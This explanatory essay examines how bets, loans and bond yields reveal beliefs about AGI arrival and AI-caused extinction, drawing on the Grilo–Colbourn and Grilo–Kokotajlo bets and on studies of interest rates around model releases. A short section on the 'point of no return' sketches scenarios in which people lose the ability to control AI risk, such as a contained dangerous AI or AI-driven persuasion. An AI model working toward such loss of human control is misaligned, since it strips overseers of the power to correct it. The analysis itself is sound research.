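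Grilo's readers and Colbourn couldn't find a form of security that worked well. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and had a rental house he could sell if he lost, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on it. A third party could hold the money, but both sides would have to trust it. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt, in case the currency's value fell. Another commenter warned that a court might treat the deal as a home loan and find that it broke the rules on mortgages or excessive interest.

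The alternative is to trust the pessimist. On Jones's figures, a lender who cares only about his average return, and who would accept either $2 with collateral or $4 without, must think a borrower without collateral has about an even chance of paying. Trust is a particular problem here because a convinced pessimist may have spent everything by the time payment is due. One reader of Caplan's post thought Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how worried he became about AI. Another, Ted Sanders, thought the biggest uncertainty was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

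Grilo calculated what share of the repayment he had to expect for the bet to beat a global share fund, where he would otherwise have invested the money. He assumed the fund would earn a real return of 5% a year, which would turn each euro into €1.20 over 3.67 years. The bet promised €2, so he needed to expect more than 1.20/2, or 60%, of the repayment. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so nearly all of the remaining 40% allowed for the chance that Colbourn would not pay. He expected to receive about 90% of the potential benefit.

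He had no collateral, but he thought Colbourn's charitable motive made him more likely to pay. One commenter suggested that a person with four years to live, or one trying to save the world, might reasonably spend everything and ignore the debt. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people who damage a shared resource for short-term gain had created the danger from AI. He also valued his reputation more than the sums he was betting. These are good reasons for someone who knows Colbourn to lend him €10,000, but they wouldn't help two strangers betting on an exchange.

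In a similar deal in 2025, Colbourn agreed to repay in two stages. A donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised to repay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. They wrote the deal as a conditional gift, hoping it would be easier to enforce than a wager. Splitting the repayment lets the donor find out sooner whether Colbourn will pay, but Colbourn has the use of the money for less time.

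Another proposal is to decide the bet on the agreed date but give the pessimist another year to pay. She could then spend all her money before that date and, if she turned out to be wrong, earn what she owed during the extra year. A critic asked how this differed from making the bet a year longer. With the extra year, the pessimist doesn't need any savings on the day the bet is decided. The delay barely affects the odds. At 2% interest, it would lower the break-even probability in the 2017 bet from 35% to 34%.

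But the grace period doesn't give the sceptic any security. He has to rely on the future earnings of someone who may have no savings, and the bet can't be much larger than what she could save in a year. If by then AI has advanced enough to take her job without killing anyone, she may not be able to earn the money. Bets on earlier milestones or protective laws also avoid waiting for the end of the world, but they measure beliefs about those events rather than about extinction.

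### Should people who expect doom borrow heavily?

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. He has a point if a prepaid bet is just an expensive loan, because anyone who would accept one should also be interested in cheaper credit. Readers of Jones's post noticed the same puzzle in 2012. One suggested buying remote land with a mortgage that falls due in a single payment at the end, and wondered why survivalists weren't deep in debt.

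How much someone should borrow depends on the probability of extinction and the price of the loan. Suppose a woman lives on $50,000 a year. She expects to live four more years until 2030, when humanity may go extinct, and another twenty if it survives. Her γ is 1, she gives extinction a 50% chance, and she cares equally about every year she is alive. If she must repay $1.20 after 2030 for each dollar she borrows, she should borrow about $95,000. She could then spend about $74,000 a year until 2030 and, if she survived, about $44,000 a year afterwards.

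She shouldn't borrow anything for her own enjoyment if she must repay $2 for each dollar, as in Colbourn's two bets, or if she must repay $1.20 and gives extinction a 10% chance. So Caplan's argument is strong against someone who can borrow at low interest and thinks extinction within a few years is about as likely as not. It is weak against someone who puts the risk at 10%, even though that would be an excellent reason to worry about AI. Such a person can consistently save for retirement, as could people who feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

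Many of the people Caplan has in mind hold the weaker view. The newsletter Slow Boring complained in 2026 that AI optimists label everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why those people don't behave as if the world were doomed. It added that safety advocates and optimists agree that AI will be extremely powerful, so they have little reason to invest differently. The economist Tyler Cowen asks why worried people don't bet on a fall in share prices, a question Shapira and Wright discuss in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Such a bet has the same flaw as an ordinary bet on extinction unless prices fall while there is still time to spend the gains.

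Colbourn does hold the stronger view, and he tried to borrow. By the spring of 2024, he had a loan against his cryptocurrency. He had also spent nearly a year offering on social media to borrow up to $250,000 and repay double in five years. One person had accepted, for about $30. After Grilo's post, several people offered him thousands of dollars or more, but he struggled to find a way to guarantee he would pay them. His case suggests that the lack of heavy borrowing may reflect the terms lenders will accept as well as what pessimists believe.

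Caplan's test also applies to Caplan himself. He says he scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction, and Colbourn is offering him a return of about 20% a year after inflation. Someone who was sure that the world would survive and that Colbourn would repay should want to lend far more than $250. If Caplan keeps the sum small because he isn't sure he'll be repaid, or because he mainly wants a public record of the disagreement, then Colbourn's side can fairly give similar reasons.

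Some pessimists have no good use for the money. One researcher who expects AGI soon replied that his work wasn't short of funds, and that only a much larger sum would let him do significantly more good. Others may worry about misleading a lender. In the 2007 discussion, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be comfortable borrowing on the expectation that superintelligence would arrive before the loan was due, unless the lender understood this. A commenter countered that a bank which privately expected falling prices wouldn't warn its mortgage customers, and that a borrower with an unusual forecast has no greater duty of disclosure than the bank. A prepaid bet avoids the problem because both sides know why they disagree.

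Another reply in the same discussion strengthens the case for borrowing. The commenter asked why anyone would worry about repaying a debt after superintelligence had arrived and gone well. Someone who thinks AI will either kill everyone or make people rich can expect to repay any debt easily. If a dollar in 2030 would do her a tenth as much good as it does today, repaying Caplan's $200 would hurt her about as much as losing $20 now. She would gladly take his $100 even if she thought extinction was impossible, but an observer using the break-even formula with 2% interest would conclude that she gave extinction at least a 35% chance.

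## Is money worth more or less after a transformative technology arrives?

A borrower who expects AI to make her rich won't mind repaying a debt afterwards, but one who expects it to take her job might. The same difference in expectations affects what they would pay for a bet on AGI, even if both are sure they will survive and that people will honour their contracts.

### An offer of $10,000

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo, who had already bet against Greg Colbourn on human survival, publicly offered a bet to anyone who expected superintelligent AI soon (Grilo 2025, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*). He would pay $10,000 if a question about superintelligent AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, resolved by the end of 2028. If it didn't, the other person would pay him $10,000 in January 2029. Both sums were in January 2025 dollars, so if prices had risen by 10%,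 the loser would pay $11,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI early, seemed likely to accept the bet. He had said he expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that, which Grilo took to mean about the middle of 2028. Grilo thought the bet was neutral for someone whose median date was the end of 2028, as long as both sides were equally likely to pay. Kokotajlo replied that the money also had to be equally useful in both cases, and that dollars received after the announcement might be worth orders of magnitude less to him. He compared the offer to a bet that pays out when the US government announces a nuclear war and tells everyone to take shelter. He wouldn't take that bet even if he thought such a war was 60% likely by 2028, because he wouldn't care about receiving $10,000 just after the government announced it.

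Grilo and Kokotajlo were partly talking about different things. Adjusting for inflation protects the purchasing power of the winnings, but Grilo agreed that the same goods would add less to the welfare of a winner whom superintelligence had already made richer. He cared about the good done by donations, because he planned to donate his winnings and was addressing people who would do the same. Kokotajlo said that he, too, meant the good done by donations.

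One person can have different value ratios for different uses of money. A woman who expects AI to make her ten times richer might have a *k* of 0.1 for her own spending. If she plans to give the money to people who would still be poor for some time after AI arrived, her *k* for donations could be close to 1. The value of her bet depends on the best use she could make of a dollar if AI arrives and if it doesn't.

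### Should donors equalise the value of their spending?

Grilo added Kokotajlo's condition to his post but doubted that it changed much. If a dollar does more good in one year than in another, he argued, donors should move money to the better year until the difference disappears. He applied the same reasoning to futures with and without superintelligence, so anyone who expects AI safety grants to do less good after superintelligence would be claiming that large funders such as Open Philanthropy are spending their money badly.

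Kokotajlo was happy to accept that charitable spending is very inefficient. A commenter on Grilo's post suggested that one reason was that Open Philanthropy seemed to have too few staff to make all the useful AI grants it could. Grilo answered that the foundation should also balance its spending on staff and grants.

But even a perfectly run foundation couldn't always do what Grilo's argument requires. It can move money from 2025 to 2029 by saving, but to move money between a future with superintelligence and one without it, it has to bet or buy assets that pay more in one of them. If it thinks a dollar does less good after superintelligence, it should bet *against* superintelligence, which is Grilo's side of his own offer. The argument gives donors a reason to trade, but it doesn't show that they have already traded enough to bring their *k* to 1.

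A foundation also can't cut its spending below zero. In Kokotajlo's nuclear example, cancelling every grant planned for the day after the announcement wouldn't make the next dollar spent that day any more useful.

How much good a donation can do after superintelligence depends on the cause. Grilo gives to animal welfare. For his earlier bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he relied on a forecast that Open Philanthropy's grants for farmed animals would be at most slightly less effective by January 2028. That forecast supports treating the value of a donation as roughly constant over time, but it doesn't cover what those grants would achieve after superintelligence. He also pointed out that people could still donate to AIs, even if AIs did every task better than humans.

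For AI safety, Kokotajlo has the better case. Grilo compared the period after the announcement to the Cuban missile crisis, when people could still reduce the danger. Kokotajlo agreed that donations might do some good then, but he thought people would already have made most of the important decisions. The wording of the Metaculus question supports him, because it requires an AI that can match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport and psychotherapy. Companies and governments would probably have made many decisions about controlling AI before anyone could confirm that an AI had met this standard.

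Grilo suggested that a later deadline could make up for some loss of value. In his example, someone has a 60% chance of winning but only an 80% chance of being paid if she wins. She still gains 8% of the stake on average (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4). A *k* of 0.8 has the same effect as that risk of non-payment.

This doesn't work when *k* is very low. Someone gains from an even-money bet only if they think their chance of winning is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is 91% when *k* is 0.1 and 99% when it is 0.01. Kokotajlo would need a deadline by which he was 99% sure superintelligence would arrive, and there may be no such date. If they changed the odds instead, and Kokotajlo thought he had a 50% chance of winning, Grilo would have to stake $1 million against Kokotajlo's $10,000. Kokotajlo concluded that no bet of this kind would be rational for both of them, which seems right.

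### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's reason for valuing early money goes back to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), which defined the "point of no return" as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought this could happen years before a superhuman AI was in use.

He gave three examples. A company might have built and contained a dangerous AI when its rivals were about to release their own, with too little time left to dissuade them. Simpler AIs might have become so profitable that nobody could win political support for restricting them. Or AI-written persuasion might have made public debate so factional that no government would listen to warnings.

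In a forum post from the same period, he put the chance of passing this point by 2030 at about 50%. He said money was useful to him only before then, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth roughly nothing to him. A reader asked whether he would still want to spend money on himself and his family during a slow decline. He answered that he would probably get by on what he had left. Money would still buy things, but he didn't expect to need more.

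He was looking for knowledge and help rather than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he offered people with later forecasts several exchanges:

- He would pay them now if they promised to admit publicly that he had been right, should they come to agree with him.
- He would pay them to discuss their forecasts with him for two hours, with a right to a second conversation.
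- They would give a share of their working hours to projects he chose for five years, and he would then do the same for them for the rest of his life.

Rohin Shah, who expected AGI later, was willing to make the promise and would sell the conversations for at most $4,000. He refused to exchange working hours because he thought he would do 10 to 100 times less good on projects he didn't believe in. Payment in work can arrive before the point of no return, but it may lose much of its value if the person doing the work doesn't believe in the project.

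The point of no return could also pass without Kokotajlo winning his bet with Grilo. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good before that point and a hundredth of a unit after it. Suppose too that, if nobody has announced superintelligence by January 2029, there is a 40% chance the point has already passed. The $10,000 Kokotajlo would then owe Grilo would be less useful, but his *k* would rise only from 0.01 to about 0.017. If he were sure the point would have passed either way, his *k* would be 1 and this reason for refusing the bet would disappear. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might fade over several years, in which case money would lose its value gradually.

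### Will savings matter after AGI?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) disputes the common claim that money won't matter after AGI. He argues that AI will let the owners of data centres, factories and software get work done without employing people. Capital would then buy more than it does now, while most people would have little to bargain with. He later explained that he wasn't advising anyone to save, and that his main concern was that societies would have less reason to care about people.

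Kokotajlo replied that money might well exist after AGI but that saving it to spend then was a bad strategy. People might lose their savings to war, redistribution or a planned economy. If they kept their savings, they might be able to buy a planet for what a house costs today, but owning a whole planet instead of half of one would hardly improve their lives. Someone who wanted to influence the future would then be competing with perhaps $100 trillion of other people's savings, whereas only billions are going into influencing AI now.

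One commenter compared saving $1 million with donating it to AI safety now. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. He thought that a careful investor could keep at least that share, and that it would give her more than ten times as much influence over the things she cared about, since few other people would spend money on them. By his estimate, donating the $1 million now would be better if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 100 million. He guessed that an extra $10 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point, or one in a million for each $1 million, so giving now would do about 100 times as much good as saving.

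That matches Kokotajlo's "orders of magnitude" and suggests a *k* of about 0.01 for a donor to AI safety. But the effect of the extra $10 billion is a guess. If the money cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, giving and saving would do about equally well.

Commenters on Rudolf's post also suggested things that rich people might still want to buy. Kokotajlo conceded that if money could extend life indefinitely, owning the second half of a planet might be worth nearly as much as owning the first. That would keep *k* near 1 despite enormous wealth. Another commenter thought money would become more valuable than ever because it could buy greater intelligence, energy or happiness, which billionaires can't buy today. His *k* could be above 1 even if AGI made him rich.

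### Lost wages and the race for capital

A more ordinary reason to need money after AGI is losing one's income. Economists have no settled forecast for wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition, depending on the assumptions.

In the main example of *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to his specification. With a γ of 4, the household's *k* is (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2. If the household thought AI had a 30% chance of doing this, it would pay up to about 58 cents for a contract that paid $1 if it happened. These numbers are assumptions rather than estimates, but they show how someone could bet on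 AGI at even odds while thinking it unlikely.

The timing of the payment can add to the effect. Grilo promised to pay in the month after the Metaculus question resolved. A worker who had just lost her job and couldn't borrow might badly need the money then, even if she expected AI to make her comfortable a few years later.

High returns on capital can make winnings paid after AGI arrives less attractive. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies an economy in which AI takes over all human work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives, and a parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21%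 more.

Households therefore have two reasons to own capital before the arrival, since it earns a return and also brings a claim on future AI labour. Lending money brings no such claim, so lenders demand a higher interest rate to make up for it. Maresca calculates one-year interest rates under two sets of beliefs about when the AI will arrive:

| How wealth affects control of AI labour | Rate using Ajeya Cotra's forecasts | Rate using Metaculus forecasts |
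|---|---|---|
| No effect (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Much more than in proportion (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Most of the increase comes from the model's assumption that wealth matters at all. The households start out identical and save the same amount, so none of them gains a larger share. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

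The exact rates shouldn't be taken too seriously. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. He also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so extra saving can't produce more of it. One reader objected that in reality savings would pay for data centres and bring the benefits of AI sooner. Maresca called this a reasonable criticism and thought both effects were probably at work.

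If he is broadly right, a bet like Grilo's pays the winner too late when the AI arrives, because the shares of AI labour are already fixed by the following month. If the AI hasn't arrived by the deadline, a dollar can still buy capital in time for a later arrival. The race for capital therefore makes a dollar more valuable in the future without AI, which lowers *k*. A household that expected to lose its wages and had little capital might still have a *k* above 1, because it would badly need the money.

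### Trading without disagreeing

Suppose Karl and a translator both give AGI a 50% chance and both have a γ of 1. Karl's *k* is 0.1, so his fair price for a $1 contract on AGI is about 9 cents. The translator expects AGI to halve her consumption, so her *k* is 2 and her fair price is about 67 cents.

Karl sells the translator a contract for 40 cents. If AGI arrives, he loses 60 cents to her, at a time when money does him a tenth as much good and her twice as much. If it doesn't, he keeps her 40 cents. Both expect to be better off on average. She is buying insurance from someone who can easily afford to pay out, though an observer would probably take him for a sceptic and her for a believer.

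Suppose Karl and the translator would each have $100,000 without AGI, while with it Karl would have $1 million and the translator $50,000. If they kept trading, they would stop at a price of 16 cents, after she had bought about 283,000 contracts. Their combined wealth would be more than five times as large with AGI as without it, so even after they have shared the risk, a dollar is worth less to both of them if AGI arrives. Reading the market price as a probability would therefore give AGI a 16% chance, although they both think it is 50% likely.

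### Disagreeing without trading

Suppose a believer gives AGI an 80% chance and has a *k* of 0.1, while a sceptic gives it a 30% chance and has a *k* of 1. The believer's fair price is 0.08/0.28, or about 29 cents, and the sceptic won't sell for less than 30 cents. The believer therefore can't profitably buy from the sceptic, even though their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points.

They could trade in the other direction, with the believer selling and the sceptic buying. At a price between 29 and 30 cents, both would gain slightly. If the believer's *k* were 0.01, his fair price would be under 4 cents and both could gain a good deal. The believer would then be betting against AGI despite thinking it very likely, and the sceptic would be betting on it.

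The believer will buy only if his odds times his *k* exceed the sceptic's odds times hers. If his *k* is 0.1 and hers is 1, his odds must be more than ten times hers. He would need to put the probability of AGI above 81% to buy from someone who puts it at 30%, but only above 34% to buy from someone who puts it at 5%. So people like Karl can still bet on AGI against someone who thinks it almost impossible.

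### What an observer can learn from a refusal

Grilo thought the likeliest reason people turned down his offer was that they didn't really believe in short timelines. That may be true of some of them. But how much their refusal reveals depends on their *k*:

| What the person expects after arrival | *k* | Accepts an even-money bet on arrival if belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar does a hundredth as much good | 0.01 | 99% |
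| Ten times the consumption, with a γ of 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| No change in the value of a dollar | 1 | 50% |
| Half the consumption, with a γ of 1 | 2 | 33% |
| The loss in Chen's example | 3.2 | 24% |

If Kokotajlo's *k* is 0.01, his refusal shows only that he wasn't 99% sure of superintelligence by the end of 2028. If he had accepted, that would have been much stronger evidence, provided he was betting for the money. For the translator, a refusal would be the stronger evidence, because it would show that she gave AGI less than a 33% chance. Her acceptance might only mean that she wanted insurance.

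In an earlier exchange about a different bet, Grilo suggested that Kokotajlo might have refused because he was worried about losing €10,000 in a world where the money still mattered. This explains the refusal better than disbelief does, because someone can worry about that outcome while thinking it unlikely.

Offering refusers the other side of the bet would do little to distinguish real sceptics from believers with a low *k*, since both would accept. Their other financial decisions might reveal more. Kokotajlo said his family hadn't paid off its student loans because he didn't expect to have to repay them, and that he had financed a car over as long a period as possible. He had also made several prepaid bets, totalling about $1,000, though he said he made them to prove he was serious, not because they were good deals. These choices fit his claim that he values early money more but, like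 other borrowing, they don't reveal his probability.

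## Can interest rates and share prices reveal when markets expect such a technology?

If millions of people shared Kokotajlo's view of debt, they would borrow more and save less, and interest rates would rise across the economy. An observer might then learn what people expect from AI by looking at the interest on long-term government bonds, without offering anyone a bet.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to bring abundance or extinction, because either expectation makes them less inclined to save. Someone who expects to be much richer has little reason to save, since money does her more good now than later, and someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save.

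When Chow and colleagues first published the argument as an essay in January 2023, long-term rates were low. The US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation, and in 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at 2.4% below inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a huge mistake.

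### What sets the rate

Suppose a typical saver can give up a dollar today and receive 1 + *r* dollars, after inflation, in a year. If that is worth more to her than the dollar today, she saves more, and if it is worth less, she borrows. The rate settles where the two are equal. Several things affect how much next year's dollar is worth to her:

- She is impatient, which reduces its value by a fraction ρ (rho).
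- Her consumption grows by a fraction *g*, which reduces its value by about γ*g*.
- Humanity goes extinct during the year with probability *h*, and the dollar is then worth nothing.
- With probability *d*, a disaster that she survives cuts her consumption to a fraction *b* of what it would have been. The dollar is then worth *b*^−γ times as much to her.

Multiplying these effects together gives

(1 + *r*)(1 − ρ)(1 − γ*g*)(1 − *h*)(1 + *d*(*b*^−γ − 1)) ≈ 1

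When the numbers are small, this simplifies to

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *h* − *d*(*b*^−γ − 1)

Economists call the first two terms the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. An annual extinction risk of 5% raises it to 8%. Faster growth can raise it much more. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year as their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, and the rule then gives a rate of 31%.

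The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers interest rates. If γ is 3, the rate starts at 7%. A 1% annual risk of a disaster that halves consumption would lower it to about zero, because a dollar would be worth eight times as much after the disaster and people would want to save more. A 1% annual risk of extinction would instead raise the rate to 8%. The drop to zero assumes that the government would still repay its debts in full. If it would repay only half, the rate would be about 4%.

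The factor *b*^−γ is the disaster's value ratio, *k*. For extinction, *k* is 0. So any event with an annual probability *p* changes the rate by about *p*(1 − *k*), and the same reasoning works over longer periods. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, a dollar repaid after ten years is worth 0.5 + 0.5*k* times what it would be worth if AGI were impossible. The rate has to compensate savers for the difference:

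| What a typical saver expects from AGI | *k* | Effect on the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, like Ruth | 0 | up 7 points |
| Riches, like Karl | 0.1 | up 6 points |
| A mixture that averages 0.7 | 0.7 | up 1.6 points |
| No change in the value of a dollar | 1 | none |
| Half the consumption, like the translator | 2 | down 4 points |
| The loss in Chen's example | 3.2 | down 7 points |

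Low rates are therefore good evidence that typical savers don't expect Karl's kind of AGI, or Ruth's, within a decade. They are much weaker evidence about an AGI that savers expect to leave them no richer. Interest rates, like individual bets, depend on both how likely an outcome is and how much money would be worth if it happened.

### Growth, mortality and saving

The argument depends on people saving less when they expect to be richer or to die sooner. To test the first part, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of economic growth. They used the rates on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, where such bonds exist. For a larger group of 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the rates on ordinary bonds.

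In the inflation-linked data, the real rate is about 0.6 points higher when expected growth is one point higher, and expected growth explains between 20% and 25% of the variation in rates. In the larger sample, the difference is only 0.19 points, and expected growth explains about 1% of the variation. The researchers trust changes over time more than they trust levels. When forecasters raise their growth forecast by one point, the real rate rises by 0.53 points on average, but growth forecasts explain at most 10% of the changes in rates.

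If γ is about a half, as that 0.53 suggests, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 percentage points instead of 28. Nobody has observed such a jump, and a relationship estimated from ordinary changes in growth may not hold for one that large. Still, a rise of even a small fraction of 15 points would be easy to see.

Andrews and Farboodi report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised 2026) that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive link between growth and medium-term rates. Earlier researchers, who mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative link. The time horizon matters because central banks temporarily slow the economy when they raise rates, which can hide the long-run relationship.

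The evidence on extinction is less direct, because Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed, or who learned more about it. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in farming after researchers corrected them. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. When fewer Sri Lankan women died in childbirth after 1946, schooling increased by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy.

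These results count against the idea that people plan only for futures in which they survive. But the people in these studies expected their families and banks to outlive them, and the researchers didn't measure interest rates.

Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, but the evidence conflicts. The 2023 essay cites research in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. The paper from later that year reports that such people saved more in American data, but that across 19 rich countries, people saved less where the fear was greater. The formula allows for either result, because someone might expect to die in a nuclear war or to survive it in poverty.

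### Would investors who expect AGI push rates up?

Chow and colleagues also appeal to the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know because anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. If rates are too low, an investor can bet on a rise by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. They estimated that if investors were wrong about AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

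But someone who expects AGI soon may not want the profit. Suppose she expects it in 2035 and thinks other investors won't believe in it until it arrives. Betting on higher rates ties up her money until she is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. She can't sell her position in 2034, because a buyer who shared her forecast would face the same problem a year later. A buyer in 2033 would foresee this and refuse too, and so on back to the present. She would do better to spend the money now.

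If that is right, a few well-informed people can't correct the rate by trading, as they might in other markets. They affect it only through their own spending and borrowing, which are small. When γ is 1, the short-term rate reflects the average extinction risk people perceive, weighted by their consumption. If people who expect a 20% annual risk account for 1% of consumption and everyone else expects none, the rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. That effect would fade as the people expecting the risk ran down their savings.

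The argument is much weaker if other investors will change their minds before AGI arrives. When the real rate on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 44%. Anyone who bet against the bond can collect the profit and spend it immediately. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and expects most investors to believe it is coming by 2031, therefore has a good reason to trade now. So low rates are evidence against a gradual arrival that most investors would recognise years ahead, but they provide little evidence about a sudden one.

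A person who wants to spend money now doesn't have to wait for anyone to change their mind. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who thought the market was wrong should borrow at low interest rates and fund AI safety work immediately. Colbourn's prepaid bets follow the same reasoning, but few philanthropists can borrow enough to affect the rate on government bonds.

### Will growth make money less useful?

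Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less useful. The economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. If AI lets people buy something new, such as a much longer life, they may value an extra dollar as much as before.

Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, citing the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep the marginal utility of money high while consumption grows without limit. People who care only about being richer than their neighbours would also have a reason to keep saving, since growth that makes everyone richer doesn't change anyone's rank. In either case *k* stays near 1, and rates need not rise before an arrival that goes well. They would still rise before extinction, because nobody would be left to buy the new goods. Low rates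 are therefore better evidence that savers don't expect extinction than that they don't expect abundance.

Uncertainty can also keep rates low. In the standard model, it lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of consumption growth. If γ is 3 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 4.5 points, enough to cancel the effect of 1.5 points of extra expected growth. This may be relevant to AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers people's expectations from the large sums that American technology companies are investing in AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the paper finds high expected growth but also great uncertainty about it.

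Another possibility is that the people who gain from AI aren't the people who decide what safe bonds are worth. Chow and colleagues replied in 2023 that rich people have more influence on asset prices, so rates should rise even if only a minority expects to become extremely rich. They also thought growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless most people benefited.

The first reply assumes that those rich people want to spend their gains early by borrowing or selling bonds. In Maresca's earlier model, the race for capital pushed rates up, but his 2026 paper examines a different case. In its main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets,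 like Karl, while the people who set the price of safe bonds, like the translator, may lose income and want to save more.

### What bond yields did when companies released new models

Because many forces affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. For each date, they measured the change in US government bond yields (the annual return a buyer would get at the current price) from 30 trading days before the release to 30 trading days after. Many of these periods overlapped, so they used a regression to separate the effects of different releases.

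Bond yields fell after new models were released, although they should rise if the models persuade investors that abundance or extinction is closer. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so the decline didn't just reflect a change in expected inflation.

To test how easily this could happen by chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For ten-year bonds, the probability of such an extreme change was under 1% when they counted 15 trading days on each side of the release and about 4% when they counted 30. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, the overall figures were 4% and 13%. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. So the evidence is fairly strong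 for the shorter period but weak for the longer one.

The pattern is clearer when encouraging releases are separated from disappointing ones. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to show faster progress. The corrected probability of seeing this by chance was 0.7% for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant.

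An earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025 and covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. It included the Chinese company DeepSeek and found an average decline of more than 0.12 points. Andrews and Farboodi concluded then that new models had made investors expect less growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Since *k* is 0 in both cases, bond prices can't show which one investors expect.

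The 2026 version treats this as only one possible explanation, and the size of the effect gives good reason to doubt it. If γ is 2, the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth, or 2.9 points of annual risk. It is hard to believe that investors became that much more pessimistic about growth during an AI boom.

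They also tested whether extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If only the chance of extinction changed, both prices would move by the same proportion and their ratio would stay the same. But the ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to run, so investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which money still matters.

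Other economists have proposed explanations in which AI raises growth but yields still fall:

- *The gains go to other people.* This is Maresca's explanation. Faster AI progress makes bond buyers fear for their own incomes, so they save more.
- *Rich people save their gains.* Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy households wealthier. They save a larger share of their wealth than other people, and some of those savings go into bonds.
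- *The government becomes a safer borrower.* Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the public finances. If so, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

Daniel Björkegren, who built on the first version of the study, found that yields *rose* around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This rise would fit Maresca's explanation if people expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it could also have other causes.

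If the releases did make investors expect AGI sooner, then under the formula, yields can fall only if *k* is above 1. For example, if a release adds 0.1 points to the annual chance of AGI and bond buyers have a *k* of 2, yields fall by 0.1 points. On this reading, bond buyers are more like the translator than like Karl, and low rates don't show that they think AGI is far away. The evidence doesn't establish this, but it makes the inference from low rates to late AGI much weaker.

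### Why real rates have risen since 2020

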